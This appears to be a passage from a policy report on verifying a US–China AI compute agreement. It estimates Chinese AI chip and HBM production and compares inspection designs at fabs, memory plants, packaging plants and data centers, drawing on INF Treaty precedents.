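Huawei's own statements provide a rough check on these estimates. In September 2026 the company said customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of Ascend 910Cs, according to *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), from the Shanghai outlet City News Service. If each has 384 chips, like the CloudMatrix 384 that Huawei introduced in 2025, they contain at least 384,000 chips. That fits the higher estimates better than the American one, though some of the chips date from 2026. Huawei also has an incentive to appear successful, and its systems don't always reach the advertised size. It announced a newer system with 8,192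 chips but showed one with 1,024 in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (2026).

### What limits Chinese output now?

The main limit on China's domestic production of AI chips is HBM. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation, by the end of 2026, even though only 20 to 30 percent of its output works. At SK Hynix, around 70 percent works. Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for foreign HBM through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two others have raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs have risen.

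SMIC could make more logic dies than Huawei can use. In Patel and colleagues' main scenario, Ascend gets at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month. Each logic die in an Ascend 950 covers about 400 square millimeters, so about 143 fit on a wafer. Even if only one in five worked, 20,000 wafers a month would provide enough dies for 3.4 million chips a year, more than twice Epoch AI's forecast. Epoch AI thinks Huawei moved from the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies to these smaller ones to get more working dies from SMIC's process.

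Smaller companies may still run short of logic chips. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warns that competition for SMIC's 7-nanometer capacity could sharply limit Cambricon's expansion. The House Select Committee's report says SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips in volume. "Advanced" here probably means more advanced than 7 nanometers, because the report also describes Chinese fabs making 7-nanometer chips for phones and AI.

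The memory shortage should ease in 2027 and 2028. CXMT's stacking plant in Shanghai will reportedly handle 30,000 "units" a month. These are probably wafers, because 30,000 stacks a month would be worth only about $72 million a year at the $200 each that Chinese buyers paid in 2024, too little to justify a $2.5 billion plant. With about 640 dies per wafer, eight dies per stack and a 25 percent yield, 30,000 wafers would make 600,000 working stacks a month, enough for 1.8 million Ascend 950DTs a year. The true number could be lower, because the 640 figure is based on South Korean dies and CXMT's may be larger.

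Epoch AI expects weak chip performance to start replacing HBM supply as Huawei's main constraint by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. A shortage of equipment could delay this shift. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT has enough tools for HBM production through 2026 or 2027 but will then have trouble expanding. Patel and colleagues think that once China has converted the lines, it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity.

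### Would HBM be the best place to start counting?

HBM seems an obvious first choice for inspectors in China because it is the scarcest part. Few sites make it, and most of the lines are new enough for inspectors to count their output almost from the beginning. China's HBM output is also still small. To build 160,000 H100-equivalents from Ascend 950DTs, China would need about 1.28 million stacks. That is around a year's HBM production by the lower estimates, and a diversion that large would be very hard to hide.

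A count at Chinese HBM makers would have missed most of Huawei's chips in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that only 16 percent of them used Chinese HBM, and that these provided about 14 percent of the total computing power. Another 34 percent used foreign HBM. Inspectors could have detected those only by counting stockpiled foreign HBM or by monitoring the plants that join memory to logic.

The other half of the chips are Ascend 950PRs, and sources disagree about whether their memory is HBM. Epoch AI infers that it isn't, because the memory is slow and appears to sit too far from the logic dies in a purported photograph. Tom's Hardware says the card built on the 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM, and Huawei calls its own memory designs HBM. If an agreement covered "HBM" without defining it, Huawei could decide which of its chips inspectors counted by choosing what to call their memory.

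The 2022 American export controls covered CXMT's most advanced DRAM, whose smallest repeating features were about 18 nanometers. The 2023 rules changed how to measure those features, and the same DRAM fell outside the limit, as Patel and colleagues describe. CXMT also renamed the process "19 nanometers". A compute agreement should therefore define memory by physical features that inspectors can check, such as stacked dies and the data rate of the finished package.

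Low yields would make CXMT's accounts unusually easy to falsify, because it could record good stacks as rejects. Seven or eight in ten of its products fail, compared with roughly three in ten at SK Hynix. If CXMT's true yield were 30 percent and it reported 20, a third of its good stacks would be missing from the records. It would have to make about 3.8 million good stacks to hide the 1.28 million that a state would need this way. By most estimates it has not reached that number, but it could within a year of the Shanghai plant opening. Inspectors should start testing rejects before then.

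HBM production is therefore a good place to watch for early growth, probably until about 2028, but a poor place to count all of China's AI chips. Coverage could improve as foreign stockpiles run out and more Ascends use Chinese HBM, but HBM will also become a weaker limit on production. China may also keep making chips with slower memory. For example, Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960PR in the third quarter of 2027 with a quarter of the memory bandwidth of the 960DT.

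Starting with memory would also leave a stock of logic dies uncounted. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough dies for 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 but enough memory for only 805,000. Huawei could quickly finish the other 370,000 once HBM became plentiful. The baseline should therefore include loose dies, even if inspectors give most of their time to memory at first.

### When are two buildings one site?

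Two SMIC fabs are joined by an overhead track, which Patel and colleagues call a wafer bridge. The track makes them one continuous clean room, yet US export rules restricted only the building that makes advanced logic. An inspection list could leave a similar gap if it treated connected buildings as separate sites.

An agreement that listed fabs by address could repeat the mistake. Suppose the advanced building starts 10,000 wafers a month and sends 1,000 of them over the bridge to the second building, which ships them as ordinary chips. Inspectors at the advanced building would see 9,000 wafers leave through its gate. If they had no access to the second building, the operator could say the other 1,000 had broken.

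If both buildings were in one material balance area, the combined account would balance, because every wafer that entered also left, but 1,000 AI wafers would still be listed as something else. Inspectors would need to check at every exit which product each lot carried. They could also put a reader on the track to record the lot number of each wafer case that crossed it.

Other Chinese fabs raise the same suspicion because of their neighbors, though no bridges between them are known. In 2024 Pengjin, a start-up not on the US sanctions list, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a sanctioned maker of advanced logic chips with ties to Huawei. Another new fab, Pensun, is next to an SMIC plant in Shenzhen. Patel and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, since machines can be moved between them.

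An inspectorate could use a narrower rule that counts buildings as one site if wafers could pass between them without going through a monitored exit. To apply it, inspectors would need a right, like the one in the Model Additional Protocol, to enter any building next to a declared fab and look for tracks, tunnels and shared clean rooms. Operators could still move wafers by truck, so they would have to declare every transfer between fabs, even when different companies own the fabs.

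### Three levels of access

Inspectors could begin with what they can learn from outside, add declarations and scheduled visits, and eventually live beside the most important plants.

| Access | Could establish | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observation and trade data | Where large fabs are, what foreign suppliers sold them, and a rough range for output | Product mix, yield, small stacking lines and Chinese-made machines |
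| Declarations with scheduled visits | A baseline, accounts for each product, and whether rejects are really bad | Diversion between visits and most undeclared sites |
| Continuous presence with short-notice inspections | What leaves each declared plant, and most misuse of those plants | Sites nobody has found and parts stored elsewhere |

Outside observers currently have to estimate China's production, and the fourfold range for 2025 shows how imprecise their estimates are. Epoch AI's central estimate puts Huawei's 2026 output at a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and its highest plausible figure is 6 percent. If Nvidia makes the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects, 6 percent would be about 1.4 million, around 500,000 more than the central estimate. That difference is three times what a state would need for a six-month training run of 10^27 operations. Taking apart finished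 chips can show where their parts came from, as in a teardown cited by Epoch AI that found TSMC logic and South Korean memory inside an Ascend 910C, but it doesn't show how many chips Huawei has made.

Trade data are more useful for chips that China imports legally. In January 2026 the United States began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and required the chips to pass through an American testing laboratory on the way, where they could be counted exactly. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) warns that after the chips arrive, buyers can move them and shell companies can hide the real owners.

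CSIS predicts that Beijing will obscure its production capacity and yields, and that Washington might discover major advances one to two years late. The prediction comes from an American analyst trying to reason like a Chinese planner, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing intends. But the delay is plausible, and in that time Huawei could make several times the number of chips needed for the run.

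Chinese companies would declare their production, and inspectors would check that the declarations matched. SMIC would report wafer starts by product, CXMT its good and failed memory stacks, and Huawei its finished chips. The Chinese government may already collect some of this information. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approves some foreign chip purchases only if the buyer also buys a minimum share of Chinese chips, and officials would need sales records to enforce such a rule.

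SMIC's slow production would help visiting inspectors. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If inspectors came every month, a diverted lot of wafers would still be in the fab on several visits. The operator would have to keep it off the records or move it next door for each visit. Inspectors could pick cases of wafers in the fab and check that they were declared, and also pick declared cases and check that they were in the fab.

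A longer production time also means more unfinished chips on the day the agreement takes effect. At 1.5 million chips a year, eight months of production is about 1 million chips, or almost 590,000 H100-equivalents. The baseline would have to include unfinished chips at every stage of production, or China could finish them later and claim they were complete before the agreement began.

Scheduled visits are least effective at plants that work quickly. Packaging and final test take around eight weeks at TSMC, so a Chinese plant working at a similar pace could start and finish a secret batch between quarterly visits. This is the main reason to consider a permanent presence, at least at the plants that join logic to memory.

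### What Votkinsk and Magna can teach

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty put American inspectors outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside an American factory. The Americans watched Votkinsk because it assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors at a Chinese fab would face a similar problem, because the same production lines make AI dies and phone processors.

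At Votkinsk, the inspectors checked missiles without entering the production halls. They X-rayed the missiles in their canisters and could have up to eight canisters opened each year. The treaty left some details unsettled, and in March 1990 the two sides disagreed about how to operate the X-ray machine. Soviet officials shipped several missiles without letting the Americans scan them. Inspectors at chip plants would need test equipment that both sides have agreed on, and a rule that nothing leaves the plant during a dispute.

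Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile the treaty banned. Both governments accepted the exchange as fair even though Votkinsk assembled whole missiles, so a compute agreement wouldn't need an exact American counterpart for every Chinese fab.

A chip plant's gate would be harder to monitor than a missile plant's, because one person can carry a case of 25 wafers. Building 160,000 H100-equivalents as Ascend 950s would take 640,000 working logic dies. If SMIC's yield were between 20 and 50 percent, those dies would come from about 9,000 to 22,000 wafers, which would fill roughly 360 to 890 cases. Guards would have to check every box and probably every worker, as some factories already do to prevent theft. However, China would need to divert two to six times as many wafers as it would for the same computing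 power in H100s made by TSMC.

The cost would be modest. Stationing 30 inspectors, the limit at Votkinsk, at each of 15 Chinese sites would take 450 people. Their salaries would total $36 million to $59 million a year at the pay rates given by Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

Short-notice inspections would address suspicions about other sites, but American experience suggests that both sides would limit them. During the INF talks, Washington first asked for the right to inspect any site at any time. It dropped the demand when Moscow seemed willing to accept it, partly because Soviet inspectors could have entered sensitive American sites. The final treaty allowed short-notice inspections only at listed sites. Under a similar rule in China, inspectors could not make short-notice visits to a stacking line in an unlisted factory, so the rule about neighboring buildings and some procedure for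 suspicious sites would be important.

### What would China risk?

An inspector's list of the machines in a Huawei-linked fab could reveal how the fab got them, because American investigators could use the serial numbers to trace the dealers and front companies that supplied them. Patel and colleagues estimated that more than half of the foreign equipment these fabs bought came from American companies. The House Select Committee wants tougher penalties for this kind of trade, so Chinese companies would expect any list to reach people who wanted to punish them.

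To reduce this risk, the inspectorate could keep machine records to itself and Washington could promise not to use inspection data to enforce export controls. Congress might object to that promise, and a later administration might break it. Alternatively, inspectors could count only wafers, stacks and packages, not machines. They would lose an independent check on the fab's capacity but could gain access sooner.

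Inspections would also show how far behind Chinese factories are. That may matter less than it seems, because Huawei has already admitted that it can't meet domestic demand for chips, as Tom's Hardware reports. Precise yields are more sensitive, because they would show American officials which controls were working and where to tighten them.

A bigger obstacle is that an agreement might interfere with China's plans. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should build an AI hardware and software system under its own control. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has said the purpose of importing chips is "to catch up better". Both statements come from the House Select Committee's report, which is hostile to Beijing, but they are consistent with what Huawei is doing. A freeze on production at 2026 levels would hold Huawei at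 less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Beijing would probably want room to grow, or deep American cuts, before it opened any fabs to inspectors.

The United States could allow China a limited number of HBM stacks in return for inspections. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked Washington to relax its HBM controls in trade talks in 2025, but didn't ask it to relax its controls on lithography tools. Inspectors could count each stack when it left South Korea and again when it reached a Chinese packaging plant, and buyers would have less reason to use smugglers. But Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Washington would be giving up its most effective limit on Chinese production, so it would presumably first insist on a firm cap and a working system for counting stacks.

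### What could the United States offer in return?

The United States can give Chinese inspectors access to its own data centers, the records of chip designers such as Nvidia, and the American plants of TSMC, Intel and Micron. But most of the logic and memory for its chips is made in Taiwan and South Korea, in factories it can't open to inspectors. If Chinese negotiators asked for the same access to production that American inspectors would get at SMIC and CXMT, the United States would need the consent of the Taiwanese and South Korean governments.

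With equal access, China would be less confident in its count than the US would be. A hidden 160,000 H100-equivalents would be 18 percent of Huawei's output in 2026 but only 0.7 percent of Nvidia's. American negotiators could therefore accept a fairly rough count in China. Chinese negotiators would need a very accurate count of the American supply chain, because a 4 percent error would be larger than Huawei's whole output for the year. Beijing would have good reason to demand more intrusive inspections than it allowed at home.

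Taiwan is the hardest case. Beijing claims the island as part of China, so it wouldn't sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state. Taiwan's government would be unlikely to let Chinese officials into TSMC, given the value of the company's processes and its experience of industrial spying. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants even though Taiwan isn't a member, under arrangements that also involve the United States. Neutral inspectors could work at TSMC on a comparable basis and give Washington and Beijing the same chip totals. Taiwan would still want something in return, such as a say in choosing the inspectors and a guarantee that they wouldn't pass on yields or designs.

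South Korea would have an easier decision, because its companies make memory both inside and outside China. Samsung and SK Hynix run some of their biggest plants in China, so inspections of Chinese memory production would cover South Korean factories too. They would also benefit most from a deal on HBM sales. Governments could use one of these plants for a trial before the United States or China opened its most sensitive fabs. At SK Hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi, for example, inspectors could practice checking that an ordinary memory line wasn't making wafers for HBM, while a second team did the same at a Micron plant in the United States.

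## Which stage, or combination of stages, would give the most assurance?

Governments are unlikely to win access to every stage of chip production at once, so they need to know how much assurance each stage adds. Inspections at fabs and HBM lines mainly guard against a state sending good parts to a secret packaging plant, while inspections at packaging plants mainly guard against the theft of finished chips. Neither would reveal chips that a state hid before monitoring began.

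### What the main proposals would monitor

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, covers the most stages. Under Article VI, monitoring starts at the fabrication of logic dies and HBM and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are in a declared data center. The notes to the article add key inputs such as EUV machines. A plant that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring is possible.

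The draft is stricter about factories than about chips, because chips last only a few years while a factory can keep making them for much longer. A state could join, build up its own supply chain and then leave. Members could therefore normally sell chips to one another, but they would need unanimous consent from an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to sell chipmaking equipment. The council could also cap yearly chip production to slow a breakout.

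The draft covers existing chips as well. Its main thresholds are:

| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | 10^23 operations | Banned |
| A group of chips in one place or working together | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

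Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A group of newer chips can exceed the memory limit before it exceeds the speed limit. Five of Nvidia's B300s exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, but it takes seven to exceed the speed limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

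Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute RAND, focus more on what data centers do with their chips. They divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work is what the operator says it is, that it follows the rules, that declared data centers do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. Counting chips helps mainly with the last task. One of their methods is to check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. They rate this above searching for hidden buildings, partly because it could still work if a state split its training among small sites.

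In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also concentrate on computing in data centers. They assume that developers will be able to train one model at many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centers too. They think that strict governance of even one part of the AI value chain is useful, and that a few years of serious work could make rules on data center computing verifiable. One way would be to install special monitoring hardware and build a data center that both sides trust.

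*Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, starts with the largest data centers and uses the chip industry's sales records to trace the rest. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while the legal stock of chips keeps growing. One contributor prefers heavily restricting the supply of chips and thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. That version would be enforced mainly at factories, whereas *Plan A* as written would require inspectors to follow a very large flow of new chips into legal data centers.

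These proposals also differ in how small a violation inspectors would have to detect. Performing 10^27 operations in six months takes about 160,000 H100-equivalents, but performing 10^24, the draft treaty's limit, takes only 160. A single rack of 72 Blackwells could perform 10^24 operations in just over five months. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for several months, and 5,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in six months.

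Inspectors can't verify a limit as low as the draft's from factory totals, because 160 H100 dies come from only about four wafers. They would need a record of every finished chip and would have to find any that went missing from it. According to the draft's notes, clusters of 100,000 H100s are easy to find, clusters of 10,000 are probably easy, clusters of 1,000 are uncertain, and clusters below 100 are expected to be quite difficult. The comparisons below use 160,000 H100-equivalents, a quantity large enough that counting at factories could realistically help.

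### When is one stage enough?

A leading AI chip needs logic dies, HBM and packaging, so a state that wants to make chips in secret needs a hidden source of each:

hidden new chips ≤ the smallest of (hidden dies ÷ dies per chip), (hidden HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (secret packaging capacity)

Suppose a state has a million hidden HBM stacks and a large secret packaging plant, but only 20,000 hidden logic dies. Each Blackwell needs two dies, so the state can secretly make at most 10,000. If it has no hidden dies, it can't make any. Complete control of one indispensable part would therefore prevent secret production, even if inspectors didn't track the others.

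This argument works only if every useful AI chip needs the part. That is true of logic dies but not of HBM, since Huawei's Ascend 950PR and several other chips use different memory.

Inspectors must also control the whole supply, including undeclared plants and parts made before the agreement. Logic comes closest to meeting this requirement because a secret fab is so hard to build, though the baseline would have to include loose dies in storage. Packaging is the weakest candidate because a state could fit a small line into an ordinary industrial building.

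Finally, inspectors have to know what happens to the part later. A count of good dies at the fab gives an upper bound on how many chips can exist, but it doesn't show where they are. That might be enough for an agreement that only caps production, but one that restricts training would need someone to track the dies until they are in a declared data center.

If Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips in a year and 2 percent of packages fail, inspectors who saw only the fab and the data center would have to rely on the packaging plant's own report that it scrapped about 120,000 packages. That many working packages would have as much computing power as about 470,000 H100s.

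### When does the least guarded route decide?

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect. They apply this reasoning to their four verification tasks, but it also applies to the ways a state could get chips for a secret data center, such as stealing finished chips or packaging stolen parts.

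The two arguments fit together. A route may pass several inspected stages, and each one gives inspectors another chance to catch the diversion. If the checks are independent and have detection probabilities *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, then

detection on one route = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)…

The state then picks the least risky route. A very good check at one stage makes every route through that stage risky, but it doesn't affect routes that bypass the stage.

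But some routes can supply only a limited number of chips. A state that hid 50,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement can't use them alone for a run that needs 160,000 in six months, even if inspectors can't find them. The route that matters is therefore the weakest one that can supply enough chips. Old chips also fail over time, while diversion from a working factory can continue for years, so adding inspections at factories can be worthwhile even if some old chips remain hidden.

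A state could also combine routes, for example by adding 80,000 stolen chips to 80,000 old ones. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as halving the threshold for each task. Inspectors worried about two routes would need to be able to detect 80,000 H100-equivalents on each, or 40,000 on each if they worried about four.

### Three designs compared

The table compares three ways to combine stages, all of which include data centers.

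| | Data centers only | Packaging and data centers | Fabs, HBM and data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Several hundred | Also TSMC's ten advanced packaging plants, its subcontractors, Intel's plants and Chinese lines | Also a few dozen fabs and memory plants |
| Main host states | The United States, China and any other member with AI data centers | Also Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Singapore |
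| Access | Server rooms, serial numbers and some sensitive sites | Also package counts, serial numbers and failed packages | Also mask records, test results and rejected dies and stacks |
| Main diversion missed | New chips that never reach a declared site | Parts that go to a secret packaging plant | Good chips that a packaging plant reports as failures |

The next table gives each design's estimated chance of catching a large diversion. The estimates assume that each account at a factory or declared data center has a 60 percent chance of revealing the diversion, and that a search for the secret data center has a 30 percent chance of finding it. Nobody knows the real figures, so the table is useful only for comparing the designs.

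| Source of the secret chips | Data centers only | Packaging and data centers | Fabs, HBM and data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chips left out of the baseline | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Chips removed from a declared data center | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Finished chips stolen before installation | 30% | 72% | 30% |
| Dies and HBM sent to a secret packaging plant | 30% | 30% | 89% |
| Dies used in secret for chips without HBM | 30% | 30% | 72% |

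Every design has at least one new-chip route that inspectors can detect only by finding the secret data center. When they inspect fabs, HBM and data centers, that route is the theft of finished chips, because the packaging plant can report them as failures. Inspectors could close most of this gap by counting packages and testing the failed ones. If that check also worked 60 percent of the time, the lowest chance of detection for any new-chip route would rise from 30 to 72 percent, which would justify seeking access to a few more sites.

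If negotiators could add only one kind of factory at first, packaging would be the better choice. Someone can steal finished chips with a truck, whereas parts stolen before packaging would need a secret packaging plant, which takes months to equip and may produce many defective chips at first. Packaging inspectors would also create the list of serial numbers that data center inspectors need. But a determined state could use the early years to build a secret plant, so inspections should extend to fabs and HBM lines before it is ready.

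None of the designs improves the first row, which depends on the baseline. The draft treaty would require comparing several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers with the clusters that owners declare. Its notes argue that even classified government projects probably bought their chips through channels that left a trace. To limit how much companies reveal, foreign inspectors could check only samples of the sales records.

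The draft's notes also describe a phased declaration of data centers. States would declare those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. Inspectors could begin with sites that are easy to confirm, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

### Making the accounts agree

When inspectors cover several stages, they can check whether the numbers from each describe the same chips. Suppose a packaging plant makes only Blackwells, and the fab and memory makers confirm how many tested parts they sent it in one quarter:

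| | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Received | 620,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Closing stock | 60,000 | 220,000 |
| Used | 600,000 | 2,480,000 |
| Needed for each package | 2 | 8 |
| Packages this would make | 300,000 | 310,000 |

The plant reports 285,000 finished chips and 15,000 failed packages, or 300,000 in total. That matches the die count, but the memory count is 80,000 stacks too high, enough for 10,000 Blackwells, or 25,000 H100-equivalents.

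The plant may have broken the missing stacks before joining them to anything, miscounted its stock, or sent the stacks to a secret line. A secret line would also need 20,000 dies, and the plant's account shows none missing. Inspectors should therefore ask to see the broken stacks and then retest the fab's rejected dies. Counting only packages and dies would not have revealed the discrepancy.

A careful cheat could keep all these figures in agreement. The fab would record 20,000 good dies as rejects, the memory maker would do the same with 80,000 good stacks, and neither would report shipping them. Comparing shipment records wouldn't reveal this, so inspectors would still have to test rejects at both factories. But two companies would have to falsify their records in the right proportion, and for leading American chips those companies are usually in different countries.

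Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each detect a diversion 60 percent of the time would detect it 84 percent of the time together:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

Now suppose both checks use the same database, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone has falsified it well enough to defeat them both. If the database is honest, each check detects 75 percent of diversions. Each check still has a 60 percent chance of success on its own (0.8 × 0.75), but together they have only 75 percent:

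0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.75

A third check using the same database would raise this to about 79 percent, and no number of further checks could raise it above 80. An inspectorate in that position would gain more from one source of evidence outside the database than from several more stages that report to it.

TSMC's fab and packaging records probably share this weakness, so the memory makers' records are a better check on either. In China, even separate companies might not provide independent records, because the government could order SMIC, CXMT and Huawei to coordinate theirs. Inspectors there would have to rely more on seeing wafers, stacks and rejects for themselves.

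Baker and colleagues add that staff interviews and whistleblower programs can also expose tampering with the technical checks. Harack and colleagues similarly point out that if the power meters, network monitors and other sensors in a data center each have their own security, a cheat has to defeat all of them to avoid detection.

### Do more stages cost too much?

Inspectors' pay is a small part of the cost. At the pay rates used for the Chinese sites, paying 30 inspectors at each of 50 factories would cost $120 million to $195 million a year, about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of what TSMC expects to spend on new plant and equipment in 2026.

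Delays could cost far more. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the inspectorate would have to approve each move. Nvidia makes about 226,000 chips in that time, at a rate of 5.9 million a year. Packaging and final test take about eight weeks, so companies could give notice before the chips were finished, and the chips wouldn't have to wait in a warehouse. But companies would need to know the destination early, and a late change of customer could hold up a shipment.

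The rule that unmonitored plants must stop production could be more expensive still. Under the draft, a technical body decides when monitoring is good enough for production to resume, but any member of the Executive Council can veto its decisions. The United States or China could therefore keep a rival's factory closed by vetoing approval to reopen it. Negotiators could reduce this risk by letting plants keep working under temporary seals and cameras while a neutral panel settled the dispute.

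### Would companies have to reveal too much?

Each added stage would expose different secrets. Inspectors would learn yields at the fab, scrap rates at the memory maker and customers at the packaging plant. Someone who saw all three could work out much more about the industry than someone who saw only one. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could leak sensitive information and concentrate power, but they consider records of who owns chips less sensitive than records of what the chips do.

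Separate companies could also use a trusted computer to compare their figures without revealing them to one another. Harack and colleagues discuss this approach for information about electricity grids. One side enters its declaration, the other enters its own estimates, and the computer reports only whether they agree. For chips, companies could enter their shipments of dies, stacks and packages, and the computer would report only whether the account balances.

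Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector could choose questions whose answers reveal more than the other side intended. With 20 yes-or-no questions, for example, an inspector could work out any whole number up to a million by repeatedly halving the range. The agreement would therefore have to fix the tests in advance and limit how often inspectors could run them. Inspectors would still need to count real parts, because a private calculation on false figures gives a false answer.

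### Would more checks cause more disputes?

Honest factories lose parts and make mistakes, so every check will sometimes raise a false alarm. If each of four independent checks had a 5 percent chance per quarter of wrongly flagging an honest state, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 56 percent (1 − 0.95^16). If each alarm led to a public accusation, the agreement might not last long.

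Inspectors could wait until two checks agree, but they would then miss more cheating. The table uses two independent checks that each detect a diversion 60 percent of the time and wrongly flag an honest state 5 percent of the time.

| Rule | Chance of detecting a diversion | Chance of a false alarm each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either check finds a problem | 84% | 9.75% |
| Act only if both do | 36% | 0.25% |

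A better rule would let inspectors ask questions and retest parts after one failed check, but require stronger evidence before they declare a violation. Baker and colleagues list a similar series of steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some chips and finally partial penalties. Accounts from several stages would make the early steps quicker. In the Blackwell example, the inspectors already know that memory stacks are missing and roughly how many, so an honest plant could settle the matter by showing them 80,000 broken stacks.
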